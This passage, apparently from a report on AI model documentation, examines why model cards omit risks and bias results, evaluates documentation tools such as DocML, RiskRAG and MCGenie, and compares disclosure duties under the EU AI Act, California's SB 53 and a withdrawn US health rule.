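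Suppose that others build on such a demonstration to translate job adverts from English into Spanish, in which many job titles have a masculine and a feminine form. The model turns "engineer" into the masculine *ingeniero* and "nurse" into the feminine *enfermera*. In this invented continuation, the bias could pass through five sets of hands:

- **The dataset's publishers** collect millions of translated sentences and release all of them. They don't count how often engineers are men, because anyone can look.
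- **The framework's developers** supply software for training and running models. They have no translations of their own to check.
- **The demonstration's engineer** reports speed and accuracy. The accuracy score is high, partly because the reference translations contain the same masculine engineers and feminine nurses.
- **A fine-tuner** trains the model further on 5,000 job adverts. The new card says that the model "may exhibit biases" and links to the engineer's card, which doesn't mention any.
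- **A recruitment site** sees a good score and a warning that would fit any language model. Nobody on its staff reads Spanish, so it publishes adverts that address engineers as men.

The engineer assumed that the next person would check, and the fine-tuner assumed that the engineer had. Nobody lied or hid a result. The engineer or the fine-tuner could have translated 50 job titles and counted the masculine and feminine forms in about an hour. The engineer was best placed to do it first, because everyone who built on the demonstration could have used the result. The fine-tuner would still have to repeat the test, since training on 5,000 more adverts could have reduced or increased the bias. Only the recruitment site knows which adverts it will publish, and it could have asked a Spanish speaker to read a few if either card had mentioned the problem.

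Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms make such roles explicit. A base developer might document the training data, a fine-tuner might report performance and safety in a particular field, and a deployer might keep the list of intended and unintended uses up to date. This would make it harder for each of them to assume that someone else had done the work. But fine-tuners would have to do much of the testing, and several of the developers Tang and colleagues interviewed had trouble evaluating harms. The base developer would still need to publish a test that a fine-tuner could rerun.

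Passing responsibility along the chain does not always protect a company. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each party can plausibly blame another, but it also notes that an organisation's reputation may suffer from a problem that began elsewhere. A technical lead at a virtual reality company, whose product depended on a Facebook platform he did not trust, told Widder and Nafus that "if anything goes wrong, it looks bad on us". Concern for reputation may therefore lead a developer to hide a weakness, or lead a company close to the customer to check what it has received from others.

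### Late and missing cards at large laboratories

A large laboratory that sells access to its own model can shift responsibility to fewer others, because it trains the model, adds the safeguards and runs the service, and has staff who can test all three. When laboratories released models without a model card in 2025, they gave reasons related to the kind of release.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the first version was experimental. OpenAI told the same site in April that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate system card. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

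"Experimental" is a weak reason to delay documentation if the public can already use the model, because the label does not make a wrong answer less harmful. The label might justify a shorter card marked as provisional. OpenAI's reason is better, but it covers only some of what belongs in a system card. If a laboratory has already tested a more capable model for help with weapons, it may learn little by repeating every test on a weaker one. But a clinic that chooses the weaker model because it is cheaper still needs to know how well it handles Spanish and whether hidden commands can take it over.

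Results published after a model's release are less useful, even when they are detailed. In the study by Reuel and colleagues, 191 of the 1,493 entries for developers' own evaluations (13%) came from documents published after release. These entries tended to be more detailed than those from the time of release. But information on the environmental impact of Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large, for example, appeared roughly six to 18 months after the models did, when many users would already have chosen a model. Readers also cannot tell from a late result alone whether the developer ran the test late or already had the result at release.

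Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for individual models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, though the companies may have tested them privately. The figures do not establish that Chinese companies are more secretive than American ones, because there is no matching count for American releases. A count of every release can also include minor versions that few laboratories anywhere would document separately.

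By September 2026, most flagship models came with some combination of benchmark results, safety evaluations, system cards and technical reports, according to Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*. They wrote after a week in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released models. They complained that the documents were hard to compare because laboratories often tested different things, or used different versions and settings of the same test.

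Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a particularly low transparency ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one, which would fit this pattern. A laboratory has reason to publish a system card because anyone can notice when one is missing, but far fewer people will notice that the card lacks an error rate for Spanish.

Incentives still leave companies a good deal of choice. IBM and Meta both release open-weight models, and both face competitors, lawyers and users who modify their work. Yet IBM had the highest score in the 2025 index, about three times Meta's. Wan and colleagues conclude from such differences that disclosure depends most directly on how much priority a company gives it.

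## What has led developers to disclose more

Researchers and lawmakers have tried to increase disclosure with reminders, examples of risks, software that drafts model cards, and laws. The results are also evidence about why documentation has gaps, because each remedy addresses a different possible cause. Reminders should help developers who forget, examples those who can't think of risks, software those who lack time, and laws those who have little to gain from disclosing.

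The small experiments run so far suggest that tools can help document facts that developers already know or have published elsewhere, but none of the tools led a developer to run a new test for misuse or bias. There is even less evidence about what the laws have achieved.

### Reminders

After auditing model cards, Bhat and colleagues built a tool called DocML. It displays the headings of the 2019 model card next to the notebook in which a developer writes and runs code. Hovering over a heading shows a description of what belongs there, and links lead to good examples. DocML warns about empty sections before it exports the card.

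The test of DocML had 16 participants, all of whom had shared a machine learning model before. Eight, chosen at random, used it and the other eight did not. Everyone received a notebook with a poor, incomplete model card. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the card, and another 20 to build a new model from the same data and update the documentation.

Three of the eight people with DocML wrote something about ethics, compared with none of the eight without it. Two of the three noted that the model used race and ethnicity. The other listed the sensitive features and discussed how the model might affect two groups.

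This is weak evidence that DocML works. If three of the 16 participants would have written about ethics anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. A technical fault also kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task. The tool did not make the cards more accurate either. The researchers had planted three mismatches between the card and the code, and the DocML group fixed 9 out of a possible 24, while the other group fixed 10.

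The experiment could also have understated the effect, because both groups had just learned about the 2019 proposal, which served as a reminder even for the people without DocML. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, a laboratory study cannot measure the effect of reminders well.

Forgetting may explain some gaps, particularly where a developer knows a fact and could report it in a sentence. But five of the eight people who used DocML wrote nothing about ethics, even though it gave them a heading for it. Hugging Face also provides headings, and tens of thousands of cards still have the default text in the risk section. Bhat and colleagues judged the platform's guides and its "model card" label ineffective, and suggested reminding developers while they build the model.

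### Examples of risks

RiskRAG, a tool by Rao and colleagues, drafts an editable risk report for developers who can't think of risks to list. It uses a description of the model to search 2,672 model cards with distinct risk text for similar models, and 649 recorded AI incidents for related cases. GPT-4o then rewrites the risks as short phrases, adapting them to the new model or dropping those that don't apply. RiskRAG matches the risks to four likely uses of the model and adds countermeasures from similar models' cards. It prioritizes risks that affect several uses or have already caused harm.

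To check the suggestions, Rao and colleagues ran the search on 215 popular models whose developers had described risks. With ten similar models to draw on, the search found 75% of the risks the developers had listed, but only 20% of its suggestions matched a listed risk. The others could be risks that the developers had missed or that didn't apply. The researchers read the suggestions for ten popular models and considered most of them relevant. However, RiskRAG suggested that one model might create misleading images, although it could only read them. Someone who knows the model therefore has to check the draft.

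In the first user study, 50 AI developers imagined using a language model to screen job applicants. They had to write an email asking their manager to approve the model and candidly describing its risks. Each developer worked from either a RiskRAG report or the risk sections of an existing model card, then read the other kind of document for a similar model and rated both.

Of the 50 participants, 74% chose RiskRAG. On a five-point scale, participants rated it 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks, compared with 3.40 for the existing cards, and 4.08 for giving clear ways to reduce risks, compared with 3.08. Its advantages in ease of understanding and relevance to the task were not statistically significant, although Rao and colleagues had designed it to link risks to particular uses. All the participants were men under 40 living in the United States.

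In a second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for describing photographs or subtitling speech, once before reading about the risks and again afterwards. The developers and designers identified more risks and explained their choices better with RiskRAG than with existing cards. Among the media professionals, the improvement was not statistically significant.

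70% of the media professionals, 63% of the designers and 58% of the developers preferred RiskRAG. The study included only 38 developers, so the true share among developers could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 72%, and it is unclear whether most would prefer it. Some participants liked the ordinary text of existing cards because it was familiar or explained the risks more fully.

These studies are good evidence that describing specific risks helps readers, which counts against the view that nobody wants the information. But the participants were choosing models, not documenting their own, so the studies do not show that examples lead developers to disclose more. The best hint that examples might do so comes from the 16 developers who helped design RiskRAG, who said they usually concentrated on technical details, often overlooked risk sections, and found the examples enlightening.

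A risk reported for a similar model may not apply to the developer's own, so it also needs testing. If RiskRAG suggests that a transcription model may invent violent language during long pauses, as happened in one recorded incident, the developer still has to find out whether this model does so, and how often.

### Automatic model cards

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* uses MCGenie, one of the two tools it presents, to test whether software can save developers the time it takes to write a card. The researchers removed the cards from 48 popular base models that had detailed ones. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files, along with a research paper if there was one, and told it to fill in a standard template. It had to cite a source for every claim and write "Insufficient information" if it found nothing.

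Twenty-six of the 48 generated cards (54%) were fully correct, and the others had one to three incorrect sections. Many mistakes were wrong details, such as the size of a dataset, and others were guesses that the files did not support. The judges were AI models, though, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had written the cards. A card could also be correct and still have many blank sections.

The table compares the generated cards with the developers' own cards, which the researchers had sorted into the same template. The blank entries are more informative than the errors.

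| Section | Blank in developers' cards (of 48) | Blank in MCGenie's cards (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Results for combinations of groups | 44 | 41 |
| Uncertainty and variation | 34 | 23 |
| Factors covered by the evaluation | 27 | 19 |
| Out-of-scope uses | 19 | 16 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |

MCGenie helped most where developers had probably written something down but left it off the card. It filled in the uncertainty section for 25 models, while the developers had done so for 14. Much of this information seems to have come from research papers. Of the models, 26 had a paper, and when the researchers withheld those papers from MCGenie, it left the uncertainty section blank for all but one.

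MCGenie had all the available files, but results for combinations of groups (intersectional results) were still blank for 41 of the 48 models (85.4%) because nobody had produced them. To find a problem like the one with older women's voicemails, developers would need recordings labelled by both age and sex, enough older women among the callers, and someone to count the errors. If nobody has done this, a program that writes the card has to leave the section blank or make something up.

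A blank does not prove that nobody ran the test. Developers may have kept the results private, and 22 of the models had no paper. But these models had some of the most detailed cards on Hugging Face, each with at least 1,000 words of description, so intersectional results are probably even rarer elsewhere.

For caveats, however, MCGenie did worse than the developers, producing them for only 36 cards when the developers had included them in 45. Some of what developers know about a model's weaknesses probably comes from working with it and appears in no other file, so a developer who relied entirely on MCGenie could disclose less.

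In a larger study, *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that subjects such as ethics are hard to document automatically. They built a benchmark from 2,541 sets of documents about models and datasets. Ten language models wrote cards from the research papers alone, and the researchers compared these with reference cards that also drew on GitHub and Hugging Face pages. On average, the models covered more than 70% of the expected content in sections such as model details and performance, but less than half in abstract sections such as ethical considerations.

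The paper gives conflicting explanations for this. One analysis links poor results to sections where the sources contain little information. Another found that giving the best model all the sources barely helped, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its difficulty in finding scattered details. But that comparison was based on quality ratings, not on how many sections the model filled in. Both causes may contribute to the poor results.

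Automation therefore supports the view that developers leave published results out of the card for lack of time. Lack of time may also be why nobody ran the missing tests, but writing cards faster does not provide labelled recordings or people who know how to look for harm. In the interviews by Tang and colleagues, one developer had that kind of help from an ethics team, which tested the model for offensive content.

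### Laws in Europe and California

A law can give developers a reason to test and disclose, which the tools do not. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply general-purpose models to document them. Regulators can request technical documentation on a model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, training, testing and evaluation results.

Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter set of information. It is supposed to give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but the Act's minimum list for them has no entry for limitations. The list includes intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the licence, the architecture, the kinds of input and output, and the training data.

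Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which comes with a standard documentation form. Under intended uses, a company may describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts or prohibits, so it can complete the entry without naming any unsuitable uses. The form has no entries for error rates by group or margins of error. The code encourages companies to consider publishing the information but does not require it.

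Developers of the most powerful models have further duties if those models pose what the Act calls systemic risks. They must test the models against attacks and describe how they looked for limitations. The code also requires them to leave a safety margin for uncertainty in the risk assessment. They send the full report to the EU's AI Office, and the code requires them to publish at most a summary.

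Most models on Hugging Face are outside these rules. Many are too small or specialised to count as general-purpose models. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties if they publish the weights and information about the architecture and use, unless the model poses systemic risks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a fine-tuner usually takes on a provider's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

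Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The report must list the languages the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions or conditions that generally apply to its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain in general terms what they removed and why.

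SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Voice-cloning scams that target one family at a time would not qualify. The law also does not require developers to report results by group or margins of error, so a clinic could learn from the report that a model supports Spanish, but not how many mistakes it makes in Spanish.

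SB 53's deadline matters more, because it would not allow the developer of a frontier model to take three weeks to publish a model card, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, Google might have argued that an experimental release fell under the law's exemption for releases made mainly for evaluation.

It is hard to tell whether either law has changed what developers disclose. Campsie and colleagues found documents with most flagship models in September 2026, which is consistent with compliance in California. But SB 53 accepts a system card as the transparency report, and the large laboratories were already publishing system cards before 2026. Comparing the same companies' entries on restrictions and risks before and after January 2026 would be a better test, but none of the audits described earlier does this. In Europe, outsiders cannot count the completed forms because companies do not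 have to publish them. The Commission's power to fine companies for breaking these rules was also due to start only in August 2026.

The wide spread of scores in the 2025 transparency index is a weak clue that the laws leave companies a lot of discretion.

### The American health rule

The most detailed of these duties applied to American health software. Since January 2025, certified health record software with a predictive tool, such as one that warns that a patient is developing sepsis, has had to show its users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include the tool's intended use and patient population, its known risks and limits, how its developers validated it and how well it performs.

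The rule has a separate heading for cautioned out-of-scope use, where developers describe the tasks, situations or populations for which users should avoid the tool. It also covers measures of fairness, though it does not expressly require margins of error. For some entries, such as validation on outside data, the developer must say when no information is available, so a hospital can distinguish unavailable information from an entry the developer forgot.

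| Duty | Limits and unsuitable uses | Fairness results | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code, ordinary general-purpose models | Acceptable use policy; no separate entry for limitations | Not required | Regulators on request, and companies that build on the model |
| SB 53 | General restrictions and conditions on use | Not required | The public |
| US health rule | Out-of-scope uses, known risks and limitations | Required for test data | Users of the software |

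The US government has now withdrawn this "model card" requirement. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, eliminated it in a rule called HTI-5, finalised in October 2026, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

ONC's rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), is scheduled for publication on 28 October. Most of its changes take effect 60 days later and a few on 1 January 2027, so the old duty should last until about the end of December 2026.

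ONC was apparently determined to remove this requirement. It had proposed dropping 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). It dropped only 14, but still removed the model card requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that, when the agency proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

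The lack of evidence that the information was useful could mean that doctors ignored it, or that nobody had studied whether they used it. The disclosure requirement had been in force for about a year when ONC proposed removing it, which left little time to study this. Hospitals may also use the information when they choose a tool, long before a doctor sees an alert.

The rule covered predictive tools that came with certified record software, so it would not have helped clinics that downloaded and installed an open-weight model themselves.

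### Do mandates produce boilerplate?

Critics of mandatory documentation argue that companies will write the vaguest text the law allows. A company's lawyers may well prefer a general warning, because it covers more situations than a specific one and reveals less about the product.

Some evidence suggests that a heading alone can produce empty text. MCTidy, the second tool in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, was supposed only to rearrange existing cards under standard headings. But it added unsupported material to the ethics section in 15 of 48 cards, and in 10 it copied the template's description of what belonged there. When Zhang and colleagues had three language models draft the same entries, the drafts on ethics were very similar, mostly because the sources contained little on the subject and the models used similar placeholder text. A company that used such tools to meet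 a legal duty could fill every section without learning anything about its model.

This kind of text can also make readers distrust the card. One developer in the second RiskRAG study thought an existing card seemed "to pretend like they're conveying actual information", and another suspected it was hiding risks.

Boilerplate is already common on Hugging Face, where nobody has to publish a model card, so removing a legal duty would not remove the reasons developers copy warnings or leave templates blank. A model designer also mentioned regulation to Reuel and colleagues as a reason to run social impact evaluations, and in that case a law would lead to a new test.

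The audit by Bhat and colleagues is weaker evidence for mandates. They suggest that company and GitHub model cards may have done better than Hugging Face cards because of explicit requirements or the developers' own motivation, but the audit cannot separate these explanations.

Companies can probably comply with boilerplate more easily when the law requires a general statement than when it requires a specific figure. The maker of a sepsis alert can meet a requirement to disclose "known risks" by writing that results may vary between patients. If the law requires the share of cases the alert missed among patients over 65, the maker has to give a figure or admit that it has none. A hospital that sees the figure is missing at least knows to test the alert on its own older patients before relying on it.
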